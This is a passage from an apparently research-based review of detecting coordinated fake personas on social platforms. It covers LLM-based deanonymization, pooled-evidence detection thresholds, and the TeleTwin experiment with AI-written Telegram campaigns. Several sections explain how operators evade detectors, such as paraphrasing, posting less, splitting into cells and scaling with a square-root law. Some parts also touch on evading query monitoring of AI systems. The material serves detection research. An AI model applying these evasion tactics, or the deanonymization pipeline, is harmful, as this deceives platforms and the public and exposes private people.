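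In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) returned to the question with 26 campaigns from 16 countries, and added ordinary accounts that had used similar hashtags on the same dates. They looked at reposts and replies between states, and at whether accounts from different states had links, hashtags, reposts or wording in common. When they simply added up each state's activity, some states seemed connected. For example, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which are a single campaign in the data, seemed connected to Qatar.

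They then ran 197 tests of whether the state-run accounts scored higher than the ordinary ones, and none was statistically significant. For the apparent connection with Qatar, the p-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies. Ordinary people discussing the same events produced similar patterns, so the patterns were not evidence that the states had worked together.

This doesn't prove that the states never cooperated. The researchers had control accounts for only some known operations, and choosing them by hashtag may have drawn in conversations that were too broad or too narrow. Their test also compares whole sets of scores, so the result would hardly change if ten personas in one country worked with ten in another, among thousands that did not.

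### Comparing what accounts write

Investigators can also compare what accounts write, even if the accounts haven't posted the same links. Matching accounts by writing style alone takes a lot of text. *AuthBench* (2026) tested how often a model could place another text by the same author among its top five matches. The best model for short documents succeeded 18.7% of the time, and the best for the longest documents succeeded 54.3% of the time. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that its method works poorly on accounts that write little or nothing in messages. It concludes that the method can support human investigators but not replace them, because wrongly blocking someone's account would harm the community.

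Language models can link accounts using the facts people disclose as well as their style. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a four-step system to do this. First, a model summarizes what each account reveals about its owner, such as a job, a city or a hobby. The system then converts the summaries into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and finds the accounts whose embeddings are closest. A stronger model picks the best match, if any, from this shortlist. Finally, the system gives each match a confidence estimate so that the investigator can discard doubtful ones.

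In the largest test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the technology forum Hacker News. The owners had publicly linked their two accounts, and the researchers removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. The table shows recall, the share of true matches the system found, when 90% of the matches it proposed were correct.

| Candidate accounts | Recall of full system | Recall of embedding search alone |
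|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (projected) | 45.1% | 12.1% |

Each tenfold increase in candidates reduced the share of matches the full system found by about nine percentage points. An older method, which compared fixed attributes such as employers and programming languages, found only 0.1% of the matches at the same precision among 89,000 candidates.

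How much people disclose matters at least as much as the number of candidates. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Every LinkedIn profile in the table had a true match among the candidates. An investigator searching for an operator's personas has a harder problem, because most accounts have no true match. With ten personas among 100,000 accounts, only one account in 10,000 has one. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a version of their system would still find about 9% of true matches at that rate, with 90% precision. To reach that precision, the system could wrongly match only about one in a million of the accounts that have no true match. The researchers tested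 5,000 such accounts, far too few to measure an error rate that low.

More personas make this requirement easier to meet. With 1,000 personas among the same 100,000 accounts, one account in 100 has a partner. The system could then wrongly match one in every 10,000 accounts that have no partner and still keep 90% precision at the same recall.

AI personas may be much harder to match by biography than the people in these experiments. Someone with two accounts has one job, one home town and one set of favorite films, and these tend to come up in both. An operator can invent a different life for each persona with almost no effort. The system would then have to rely on what the personas share because of the operator's purpose or knowledge.

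An AI provider can make a similar comparison between the requests it receives. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that matches anonymous conversations to users' earlier ones. It correctly identified at least one conversation for about 50–75% of users in SWE-Chat, a collection of programming conversations, but for at most about 10% of users in the more general WildChat. At the threshold used, the method would also wrongly match 10% of people who were not among the known users. A provider that checked 100,000 unrelated customers this way would wrongly match about 10,000 of them, so a match could help it decide whom to investigate but would not be enough to justify a ban.

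### AI lowers the investigator's costs too

Language models that write posts for a thousand personas can also read those posts. Lermen and colleagues also tested an AI agent that searched the web for the person behind a profile, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a newer experiment by researchers from ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and the AI evaluator METR. AI matched the results of professional private investigators in that experiment, and its work cost $16 while theirs cost nearly $300.

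Investigators also need less specialist skill than they once did. In 2008, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov designed a statistical method that matched supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) gave GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 only general instructions to compare films, ratings and dates, and the models reproduced this attack in pools of 1,000 users.

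At $1 to $4 per profile, examining 1,000 suspected personas would cost $1,000 to $4,000. That is close to the cost of setting them up with American phone numbers and some bought followers, which would be $1,660 to $2,260. But an investigator without a list of suspects would also have to pay to examine innocent accounts. On a platform with 100,000 accounts, examining all of them would cost $100,000 to $400,000, whether the operator had ten personas there or a thousand.

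Asking a model to compare all 5 billion pairs would cost $5 million, even at a tenth of a cent per comparison. A cheap embedding search that gives each account a shortlist of 15 reduces this to 1.5 million comparisons, or $1,500. In Lermen and colleagues' test with 10,000 candidates, about 80% of true matches made a shortlist of that length, and the search never passed the other roughly 20% to the stronger model.

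## Combining weak evidence across a group of accounts

When the evidence for no single pair of accounts is convincing, an investigator can pool the scores of all pairs and look for the pattern a linked group would produce.

### A block of raised scores

The similarity scores for every pair of n accounts can be arranged in an n×n matrix, with one row and one column for each account. The scores of independent pairs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If k of the accounts share an operator, the scores between those accounts average μ instead. Listing those accounts first would gather the raised scores into a k×k block in one corner, but an investigator doesn't know which accounts they are, so the raised scores are scattered through the matrix.

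If 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are personas, only about one score in 10,000 comes from a pair of personas. If μ is 0.5, no single score is enough to link two personas, because about 22% of independent pairs score above 0.5 by chance.

The simplest test for a block, called the sum test, adds up all the scores. This example has about 5 billion pairs, and for independent accounts the total has a standard deviation of about 70,700. The operator's 499,500 pairs add about 250,000 to the total when μ is 0.5. Chance would hardly ever produce a total that high, but the total doesn't show which accounts raised it.

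The spectral test finds the account weights that maximize the weighted total of the scores. This maximum is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Random scores alone produce a value of about 2√n, or 632 here. A strong enough block raises the value and gives its members the largest weights, so the test can also suggest which accounts to suspect.

An investigator could in principle try every group of k accounts and keep the one with the highest total. This exhaustive search can detect weaker blocks than the spectral test can, but there are about 3 × 10⁴³ ways to choose ten accounts from 100,000.

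### How alike the personas have to be

Iannucci and colleagues derived the value of μ at which each approach starts to work.

| Boundary | Value of μ | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Information limit | The smaller of √(2 ln(n/k)/(k−1)) and √2·n/k² | Below this, no test works, however much computing it uses |
| Spectral test | √n/(k−1) | Above this, the largest eigenvalue reveals the block |
| Sum test | √(2n(n−1))/(k(k−1)) | Above this, the total of all scores reveals the block |

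"No test works" means that, for any test, the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of missing a real group is at least 0.34. An investigator with an ordinary computer can use either the sum test or the spectral test, whichever needs less similarity. With 100,000 accounts, the spectral test needs less for groups of up to about 447 personas, and the sum test needs less for larger groups.

| Personas among 100,000 accounts | Information limit | Spectral test | Sum test | Practical threshold |
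|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 35 | 1,571 | 35 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 3.2 | 14 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.096 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.0014 | 0.032 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |

The practical threshold falls from 35 to 0.0014 as the group grows from ten personas to 10,000. An average score of 35 is out of reach because every pair would need about 16 shared items, each with the lowest p-value the timing test can produce, and because Iannucci and colleagues cap their scores at 20. By contrast, a μ of 0.0014 lowers the typical (geometric mean) p-value of a pair from 0.3679 to 0.3674.

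These formulas are approximations for large populations. For ten personas, the exact equation gives an information limit of about 0.94 instead of 1.4. A test is also still unreliable when μ has just crossed its threshold. At the sum threshold, the group raises the total by one standard deviation, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch it about 26% of the time. For that test to catch a group of 1,000 personas 95% of the time, μ would have to be about 0.47.

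For small groups, practical tests need much more similarity than is needed in principle. With 100 personas, the spectral test needs more than eight times the similarity at the information limit. *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* (2018) explains that this gap closes once the group size k exceeds about n^(2/3), or roughly 2,150 personas here. The argument that no fast algorithm can close it for smaller groups depends on the planted clique hypothesis, an unproven assumption that a small, fully connected group hidden in a random network is hard to find. For groups smaller than √n, or 316 accounts here, Iannucci and colleagues can show only that the sum and spectral tests fail.

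Looking for individual pairs can work better than either test when the group is small, because linked pairs vary in score and one very strong match may be enough. In Iannucci and colleagues' model, at least one pair on average would pass a Bonferroni correction for all 5 billion pairs once μ reaches about 5.7 for ten personas, or 2.0 for 100. But this requires the investigator to trust p-values of one in 100 billion. Iannucci and colleagues cap their scores partly because nobody has checked their null models for p-values that small.

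Pairs of accounts in the known operations averaged between 0.37 and 3.43, depending on the null model. Ten personas synchronized to that degree would fall below both the spectral threshold and the single-pair threshold. A hundred would exceed the spectral threshold only under the uniform-modality model, and a thousand would exceed it under all four null models.

### Detecting a group without identifying it

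For 10,000 personas, the sum test needs a μ of 0.0014 and the spectral test needs about 0.03. When μ is between those values, an investigator could establish that some accounts are linked but not identify which ones.

*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) studies a similar problem in product reviews. Its method first checks whether a product's ratings over some period look unusual, without considering who wrote them. It then scores each account by adding up how unusual the ratings were whenever that account took part. An account that repeatedly reviews products when their ratings are distorted gets a high score, while an equally active account that reviews ordinary products does not.

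The researchers inserted fake ratings into historical Amazon data and varied how many accounts posted them. When each account was used only once, the scores distinguished fake accounts from real ones no better than guessing. As accounts were reused more, the chance that a fake account outscored a real one rose from 50% to about 80%, though the fake ratings hadn't changed. An operator with a fixed number of reviews can therefore make its personas harder to identify by spreading the reviews across more of them, but the distortion in the ratings remains just as visible.

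In practice, a small bias in the pair scores can also set off the sum test. With 100,000 accounts, the test reaches its threshold when the average excess across the whole matrix is only 0.000014 per pair. In the data on known operations, ordinary pairs typically had an average score of 0.005 under the account-activity null model, about 350 times that amount. A bias of that size would set off the test even in a population with no operator. The spectral thresholds of 0.32 for 1,000 personas and 0.03 for 10,000 are therefore more realistic guides. The same bias can also raise the largest eigenvalue, but it spreads the weights over nearly every account instead of concentrating them on a few.

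### How fast a growing operator has to diversify

When an operator adds personas to a population of fixed size, the random variation in the sum of all scores stays the same. The operator's contribution to the sum is roughly μk²/2, so to keep it constant, the operator must cut μ in proportion to 1/k². Ten times as many personas therefore have to be a hundred times less alike. A tenfold cut is enough for a list of suspects, where extra personas also add random variation, and against the spectral test.

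The old personas make this harder. Suppose an operator's first 1,000 personas have a μ of 0.14, right at the threshold. Their pairs already contribute about 70,000 to the total, which is the whole allowance. If the operator expands to 10,000 personas, the 49.5 million new pairs must contribute almost nothing, unless the operator can also make the first 1,000 less alike. The operator can change what those personas post from now on, but investigators may have saved their earlier posts.

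Having more accounts to hide among helps the operator. The table starts from 1,000 personas among 100,000 accounts, where the sum test needs a μ of 0.14 and the spectral test needs 0.32.

| What grows | New group and population | Sum test | Spectral test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas tenfold | 10,000 among 100,000 | 0.0014 | 0.032 |
| Population tenfold | 1,000 among 1 million | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Both tenfold (constant share) | 10,000 among 1 million | 0.014 | 0.10 |
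| Personas tenfold, population a hundredfold | 10,000 among 10 million | 0.14 | 0.32 |

An operator with a fixed number of personas becomes harder to find as a platform grows. But if it adds personas to stay at 1% of all accounts, it becomes easier to find unless it makes them less alike. To stay equally hard to find without making them less alike, it can increase their number only in proportion to the square root of the total number of accounts.

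### The square-root law of steganography

Researchers who study steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking files, reached a similar result. Ker's 2006 workshop paper *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* considers a criminal who hides data in some of the pictures on a computer. Investigators have a detector that is too unreliable to judge any one picture, so they combine its results for all of them. In many situations, the amount the criminal can safely hide grows only with the square root of the number of pictures, so someone with 100 times as many pictures can hide only ten times as much.

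For linked personas, each pair of accounts corresponds to a picture, and each linked pair to a picture with something hidden in it. A population of n accounts has about n²/2 pairs, so the number of linked pairs can safely grow in proportion to the square root of that number, which is proportional to n. Since k personas form about k²/2 linked pairs, k can grow in proportion to √n, which matches the last row of the table.

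Ker also asked whether the criminal should put a little data in every picture or a lot in a few. If investigators average the detector's results, the choice makes no difference, because only the total amount of data matters. If they count how many pictures look suspicious, the criminal does best by filling a few pictures completely. The sum test behaves like the average, so an operator who makes each linked pair half as alike gains nothing if the number of linked pairs doubles.

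Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009) explain in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* that the law does not apply to perfect hiding methods, whose capacity can grow in direct proportion to the material available. They proved the law for imperfect methods under certain assumptions about the files and the changes made to them. They argue that perfect methods are unlikely for complex material such as digital media, because nobody knows its exact statistics. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, calls the law a robust rule of thumb for imperfect systems. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) is more cautious, noting that some models allow faster growth and that researchers disagree about which models are realistic.

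The equivalent of a perfect method would be a set of personas that resemble one another exactly as much as strangers do. Then μ would be zero, and adding personas would not raise the total. An AI operator might get close to this in wording or posting times, but could hardly do so in the links and targets that the campaign exists to promote.

### Dividing the personas into cells

An operator can avoid one large block by splitting its personas into cells that share nothing with each other. A hundred cells of ten contain 4,500 linked pairs, while a single group of 1,000 contains 499,500. Among 100,000 accounts, the sum test would need a μ of about 16 within each cell, instead of 0.14 for the single group. The spectral test would need 35, the same as for one group of ten.

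Dadon, Huleihel and Bendory (2023) analyzed a closely related model with several hidden blocks in *Detection and Recovery of Hidden Submatrices*. Adding more blocks of the same size makes it easier for a sum test to detect that blocks are present, but doesn't make them easier to locate. An operator with 1,000 cells of ten accounts would therefore be easier to detect than one with 100 such cells, but each cell would be about as hard to find in either case.

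Cells offer less protection against a search for individual pairs. Among 4,500 linked pairs, about one would pass the single-pair test at a μ of 2.0, far below 16, so the operator also has to keep the personas within each cell fairly dissimilar. Each pair found still exposes only one cell of ten personas.

Dividing personas into separate cells makes them harder to link, but it also limits how they can coordinate. In a single group of 1,000, 999 personas can repeat or endorse a claim that another posts, compared with only nine in a cell of ten. Different cells also can't promote the same website, attack the same politician on the same day or use accounts bought in the same batch, since any of these would connect them.

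A little overlap between cells is enough to undo much of the benefit. Suppose μ is 5 within each cell, and a shared campaign message raises the average score of pairs in different cells to 0.1. Pairs within cells add 22,500 to the total, and the 495,000 pairs between cells add 49,500. The total, 72,000, is just above the sum test's threshold.

How much an operator loses by using cells depends on its goal. An operator that wants to make one claim look popular needs many personas to support it visibly. One that wants to influence 100 small forums on 100 local questions would lose much less.

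### Results on 26 known operations

Iannucci and colleagues compared their thresholds with data on the 26 known operations. They built 199 networks, each covering one operation and either one type of action, such as reposting or using hashtags, or all types pooled. They used the platform's labels to measure μ and classed each network as easy (above a practical threshold), hard (below it but above the information limit) or impossible. Some networks had no measurable signal. They then ran a spectral method on each network, setting it to select as many suspects as there were labeled accounts.

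The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of suspects who belong to the operation with the share of the operation found. A perfect score is 1.

| Null model | Easy | Hard | Impossible | No signal | Median F1 in easy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 168 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Uniform-account | 162 | 26 | 10 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Account-activity | 107 | 24 | 51 | 17 | 0.56 |
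| Item-virality | 72 | 13 | 14 | 100 | 0.35 |

The share of networks classed as easy ranged from 36% under the item-virality model to 84% under the uniform-modality model. Within each null model, the classes predicted recovery fairly well. In hard and impossible networks, the median F1 was at most 0.04, meaning the method found almost none of the operation.

Even in the easy networks, the method typically found only 34% to 38% of an operation's accounts, counting those missing from the network. Under the uniform-modality model, it did better than picking accounts at random in 123 of the 168 easy networks.

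These results still improve on earlier ones. In *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) tested 20 methods on the same operations, and the best had a median F1 of 0.39. The new method reached 0.62 on reposts under the uniform-account model, also measured against all of each operation's accounts. Both evaluations relied on information that an investigator wouldn't have. The new method was given the number of accounts to pick, while the earlier study scored whichever cluster best matched the known answer. An investigator also couldn't tell in advance whether a network was easy, because calculating μ requires knowing which accounts are linked.

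### Combining several kinds of trace

An investigator can also combine different kinds of trace, such as shared links, hashtags and reposts. If a group leaves independent and equally strong evidence in M kinds of trace, adding the scores multiplies the signal by M but the random variation by only √M, so every threshold on μ falls by a factor of √M. With seven kinds of trace, the spectral threshold for 100 personas among 100,000 accounts would fall from 3.2 to 1.2, so an investigator could detect a group whose evidence is too weak in any one kind of trace.

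The gain was smaller in the 26 operations. A typical pair of accounts had shared items in only 1.34 of the seven kinds of trace, so there was little evidence to combine. Members of the same operation also behaved differently. If some personas repost and others push hashtags, combining the two kinds of trace mixes each subgroup's strong signal with the other's lack of signal.

When the traces were pooled, 18 to 23 of the 26 operations were easy to detect, depending on the null model, but each of those was already easy to detect in at least one trace alone. Recovery was worse in the combined networks. Under the uniform-account model, one search method's median F1 fell from 0.69 in the easy single-trace networks to 0.39 when the researchers added the scores and 0.19 when they pooled the p-values. Part of the drop may come from a harder task, since the combined networks included more ordinary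 accounts and nearly the whole operation.

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues had already argued for analyzing each trace separately before combining them. An operator can have its personas like or follow many random accounts, and if an investigator merges all the traces into one network, these random connections can hide the meaningful ones. Analyzing the traces separately confines the random connections to the kinds of action the operator used to create them.

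Combining evidence across an account's partners may help more than combining it across traces. For each of nine operations, Silva and colleagues ranked accounts by how suspicious they looked, then calculated how often an account from the operation ranked above an ordinary one. This averaged 63% when they judged each account by its most suspicious match in any trace. Multiplying p-values across all of an account's partners raised the average to about 75%, and multiplying across traces as well added less than one percentage point.

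Scores for individual operations varied widely around the average. The full method scored 100% on a Venezuelan operation and 97% on the Cuban one, but only 34% on one of the Iranian operations, which is worse than guessing. Using only the most suspicious match scored 54% on that operation, so adding more evidence made the ranking worse. This can happen when ordinary accounts resemble one another more than the operator's personas do.

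### Groups of ordinary accounts that look linked

The block model treats everyone outside the operation as independent, but real users share interests, causes and daily routines, so they form blocks too. In the pooled networks, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts that Iannucci and colleagues' spectral method picked belonged to the operation, depending on the null model. The groups it found were typically 1.5 to 3.8 times as synchronized as the operation.

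More data does not remove this problem, because it also strengthens the evidence that ordinary users are alike. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, found a similar limit in requests to AI systems, where a linked group stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive group of ordinary users. The paper found no detector that was both well calibrated and powerful when linked accounts made up 2.5% or less of the population.

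### Which assumptions fail

The thresholds depend on several other simplifications, most of which fail in real data.

| Assumption | What happens in practice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of different pairs are independent | Pairs that share an account tend to score alike | More random variation, so more false alarms |
| Scores of ordinary pairs average zero | The average depends on the null model and is often slightly above zero | The sum test can raise an alarm when there is no group |
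| The personas form one uniform block | Subgroups behave differently | Some personas are much easier to find than others |
| The investigator knows k | The investigator usually has to guess | Recovery gets worse |
| Every pair has a score | Many pairs share nothing and get a zero | Less random variation, so the real thresholds are lower |

Small departures from independence matter because there are so many pairs. Suppose some accounts are slightly more synchronized with everyone else than others are, perhaps because they post at popular hours. If this tendency has a standard deviation of 0.01 across accounts, it is too small to detect in any single pair. But each account's tendency affects all 99,999 of its pairs, which makes the random variation in the total about 4.6 times larger. The sum test's threshold for 1,000 personas would then rise from 0.14 to about 0.65.

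Searches are also less accurate when the size of the group is unknown. Iannucci and colleagues tested two versions of a search for unusually synchronized groups. Under the uniform-account model in easy networks, the version that was given the number of accounts to return had a median F1 of 0.67, while the version that had to estimate the number had a median of 0.35.

Combining weak evidence across personas rests on the basic assumption that they form an identifiable group, and whether they do depends on the kind of trace examined. Around 2010, several proposed defenses against fake accounts assumed that an operator's accounts would befriend one another, forming a tight cluster with few links to real users. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) tested this on about 660,000 fake accounts from Renren, then China's largest social network, and found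 that about 80% were not friends with any other fake account.

Most of the remainder belonged to one group of 63,541 accounts, which was also loosely connected. Its members had 134,941 friendships with one another and 9.8 million with ordinary users. Only about one in 15,000 of the possible friendships within the group existed. The order in which the accounts made friends suggested that most of the links between them were accidental. Operators used software that sent friend requests to popular users, and these included successful fake accounts. Fakes accepted nearly every request, so the software sometimes connected them without the operators' knowledge. These connections could also join the accounts of unrelated operators.

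Renren did catch fake accounts through other behavior. In a test sample, every account that sent more than 20 friend requests an hour was fake, and real people accepted few of the fakes' requests. Renren banned about 100,000 accounts in six months using a detector that combined these signs with a third, that the friends of a fake account were rarely friends with each other. The detector checked each account separately, so it found fakes but did not link them to each other.

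## Experiments on AI-varied wording, timing and behavior

The known operations in those tests date mostly from before language models could write convincing posts. To study AI-written campaigns, researchers usually have to create their own, which also lets them know exactly which accounts are linked.

### AI-written campaigns among real Telegram channels

In *TeleTwin*, Despoina Antonakaki and Sotiris Ioannidis inserted such campaigns into real data from Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast posts to their subscribers, without posting anything to the app itself. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels published between March and August 2025, during the wars in Gaza and Iran. They added 5, 10 or 20 invented channels run by one simulated operator and measured how well detectors could pick them out.

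Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, wrote all the posts for the invented channels. Each channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day about that day's headlines. In most campaigns, each channel also published four posts a day promoting a made-up story, such as one claiming that a fictitious relief group was diverting aid convoys. The channels either copied the story word for word, paraphrased it, split it between English and Russian, or retold it in the styles they were imitating. They posted it within five minutes of one another or spread it over six hours, and some campaigns included a shared link.

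The researchers tested five detectors. Three look for familiar signs of coordination: identical text within an hour, the same link within an hour, or two channels posting in the same two-minute slots more often than their activity would predict. The fourth measures how many words and phrases two posts share. The fifth compares the meaning of posts using embeddings from a multilingual model, so it can match an English post with a Russian translation.

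The table shows each detector's AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen campaign channel scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For a campaign with n channels, the last column shows the share of the meaning-based detector's n highest-ranked channels that belonged to the campaign. The results are averages over three versions of each campaign.

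| Campaign (ten channels unless stated) | Identical text | Shared link | Synchrony | Word overlap | Meaning | Campaign share of top places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Paraphrased, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Paraphrased, over six hours, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% |
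| Paraphrased, over six hours, 5 channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Paraphrased, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Paraphrased, over six hours, 20 channels | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Vague rumor in borrowed voices, over six hours | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 90% |
| The same, but one campaign post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 3% |

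Each of the first three detectors worked only when the campaign left the trace it looks for. Paraphrasing defeated the search for identical text, spreading out the posts defeated the synchrony test, and dropping the link defeated the link test. An operator loses nothing by making these changes. The identical-text detector even scored below 0.5, which means it rated the linked channels as less alike than unrelated ones. This is probably because real channels sometimes publish identical text and the paraphrasing channels did not.

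Meaning was much harder to vary, because every channel still had to push the same story. At four campaign posts a day, the meaning-based detector had an AUC of 1.00 whatever the campaign's size, style, language or timing. It found campaigns that mixed English and Russian as easily as those in one language.

### What changed with the size of the campaign

Word overlap is the only trace in this experiment that clearly changes with the number of channels. For paraphrased campaigns spread over six hours, its AUC rose from 0.63 with five channels to 0.88 with ten and 0.95 with 20.

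Part of this increase comes from how the detector scores channels. It measures the strength of the tie between two channels by dividing their number of matching posts by the geometric mean of their total posts. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. In a campaign of five, each channel has only four partners, so its fifth tie has to be with a channel outside the campaign. In a campaign of 20, all five ties can come from the closest matches among 19 partners. The detector never adds up the evidence from all 190 pairs, so the experiment doesn't test the theoretical thresholds for pooled evidence.

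Posting less often hid the campaign far better than rewording did. When ten channels each retold a vague rumor in its own voice four times a day, they filled nine of the detector's top ten places on average. When each posted once a day, they filled about one of the 30 places in the top-ten lists for the three versions, roughly what choosing channels at random would have produced.

The AUC for that quiet campaign was still 0.87, meaning that a typical campaign channel ranked above 87% of the 195 ordinary ones. But that leaves about 25 ordinary channels ranked above it, more than enough to fill the top ten.

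A rough calculation shows why the posting rate matters so much. Suppose two campaign channels have matching posts only when they push the same story at the same time. If each makes four campaign posts and ten ordinary ones a day, the strength of their tie is 4/14, or 0.29, and five ties add up to 1.43. With one campaign post a day, the tie is 1/11, or 0.09, and five add up to 0.45. In one week of the real data, the median channel scored 0.14 and one in ten scored above 0.44, so the campaign posting once a day would be hard to tell apart from the most repetitive tenth of ordinary channels.

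Posting less also cut the total from 40 campaign posts a day to ten. An operator would need 40 quiet channels to get back to 40 posts, but the researchers tested quiet campaigns only with ten. The extra channels would do little to raise the researchers' score, because it counts only five ties per channel, and five ties of 0.09 add up to 0.45 in any campaign of more than five channels. If a detector added up all of a channel's ties instead, each quiet channel would score about 0.8 in a campaign of ten and 3.5 in a campaign of 40. Ordinary channels' scores would also rise, since each has nearly 200 others to match, so only an experiment could show whether the larger campaign would stand out.

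The population was also small, at 195 channels. When the researchers set the meaning-based detector to catch 80% of the channels in a campaign with four posts a day, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels, or less than one channel on average. In a population of 100,000, the same rate would produce up to 300 false positives alongside eight of the operator's ten channels. A perfect ranking of 195 channels can't show whether the error rate in a larger population would be below 0.3%.

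Real operators may be harder or easier to catch than the simulated ones. The simulated channels had only two weeks of history, while a real operator can buy or build older accounts. On the other hand, the channels' ordinary posts all reacted to the same headlines, mostly from Russian state outlets, which may have made them more alike than a careful operator's posts would be.

### Which ordinary channels the detectors flagged

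The meaning-based detector had to flag 16.6% of ordinary channels (about 32) to catch eight of the ten channels in the quiet rumor campaign. Only one in five flagged channels would therefore belong to the campaign.

The detector's mistakes varied by type of channel. It wrongly flagged 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 29% of those that aggregate open-source intelligence, and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It also wrongly flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels and 2% of Palestinian and other Arab channels, but no Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies or state outlets as each other were most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

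The word-overlap detector affected different communities. During the Iran–Israel war, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels in the data (62.5%), but only 8% of Palestinian and other Arab ones. These groups are too small for precise rates, but using either detector to remove accounts automatically would have silenced some political communities much more than others.

### When AI writes the ordinary posts too

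The researchers also built a simulated Telegram, the "digital twin" that gives *TeleTwin* its name. In it, Qwen2.5-72B played 100 ordinary channels as well as the campaign's. Each simulated channel had a real channel's description, sample posts, language and posting habits. The news came from the real messages of 20 state-affiliated channels.

Every detector failed there. The meaning-based detector had perfectly ranked a paraphrased campaign with four posts a day among real channels, but its AUC for that campaign there was 0.61 in one run and 0.58 in another. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels, depending on the run.

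The main reason was how closely the simulated channels resembled one another. Their median similarity score was 6.1, about 40 times the real channels' 0.14. This comparison left out the campaign channels, so it measures only how alike the supposedly independent ones were.

Each campaign channel in the simulation also published more ordinary posts, an average of 45.5 a day instead of ten. By the same rough calculation as before, this would reduce the score from each channel's campaign posts to about 0.40, close to that of the quiet campaign. The extra posts alone could therefore have made the channels hard to find. But even the original score of 1.43 would not stand out when the typical ordinary channel scores 6.1.

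A real platform is unlikely to become this uniform. All the simulated channels used one model, read a shared stream of news and wrote about the conflict roughly twice as often as their real counterparts. A classifier distinguished their posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96. Still, the simulation suggests that if ordinary people let AI write more of their posts, independent pairs could become more alike, which would lower the signal strength even if operators changed nothing.

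Successful persuasion can also create false positives. In some runs, ordinary simulated channels read the campaign's posts. In each of the two runs with a paraphrased campaign, 15 of these channels began repeating its claims, and the detector flagged 64 to 66 ordinary channels, including 11 that the campaign had influenced. When no ordinary channel could see the campaign, none repeated its claims. On a real platform, an investigator comparing only the content of posts could mistake a campaign's audience for its members.

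### How different one model's personas are

The simulated channels had different histories and politics, but the same model made them sound alike. Other experiments have measured more directly how much a model's writing varies.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2 on this measure. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, so an operator who switches between models may gain less variety than expected. Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and self-help.

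But two answers to the same request will be similar whoever writes them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) proposed a stricter null model that compares answers to the same request that express different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. In the original study, answers to the same request passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Some excess similarity therefore remained, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

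Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

They also tested whether different instructions make a model's answers more varied. When a single model was asked to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the number of independent ways in which its answers differed rose from 17 to 29, by one statistical measure. The estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. This suggests that giving a model a new persona would help an operator vary the wording more than the arguments.

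Some personas are also easier to distinguish than others. *Back in Style* (2026) measured the writing style of simulated users and found that methodical, anxious and technophobic personas stood out most. For every model tested, a tech-savvy expert and a busy multitasker could be told apart no better than chance. Both were defined mainly by a lack of stylistic markers, which may have left few features to recognize. Stronger models did not always produce more distinct styles.

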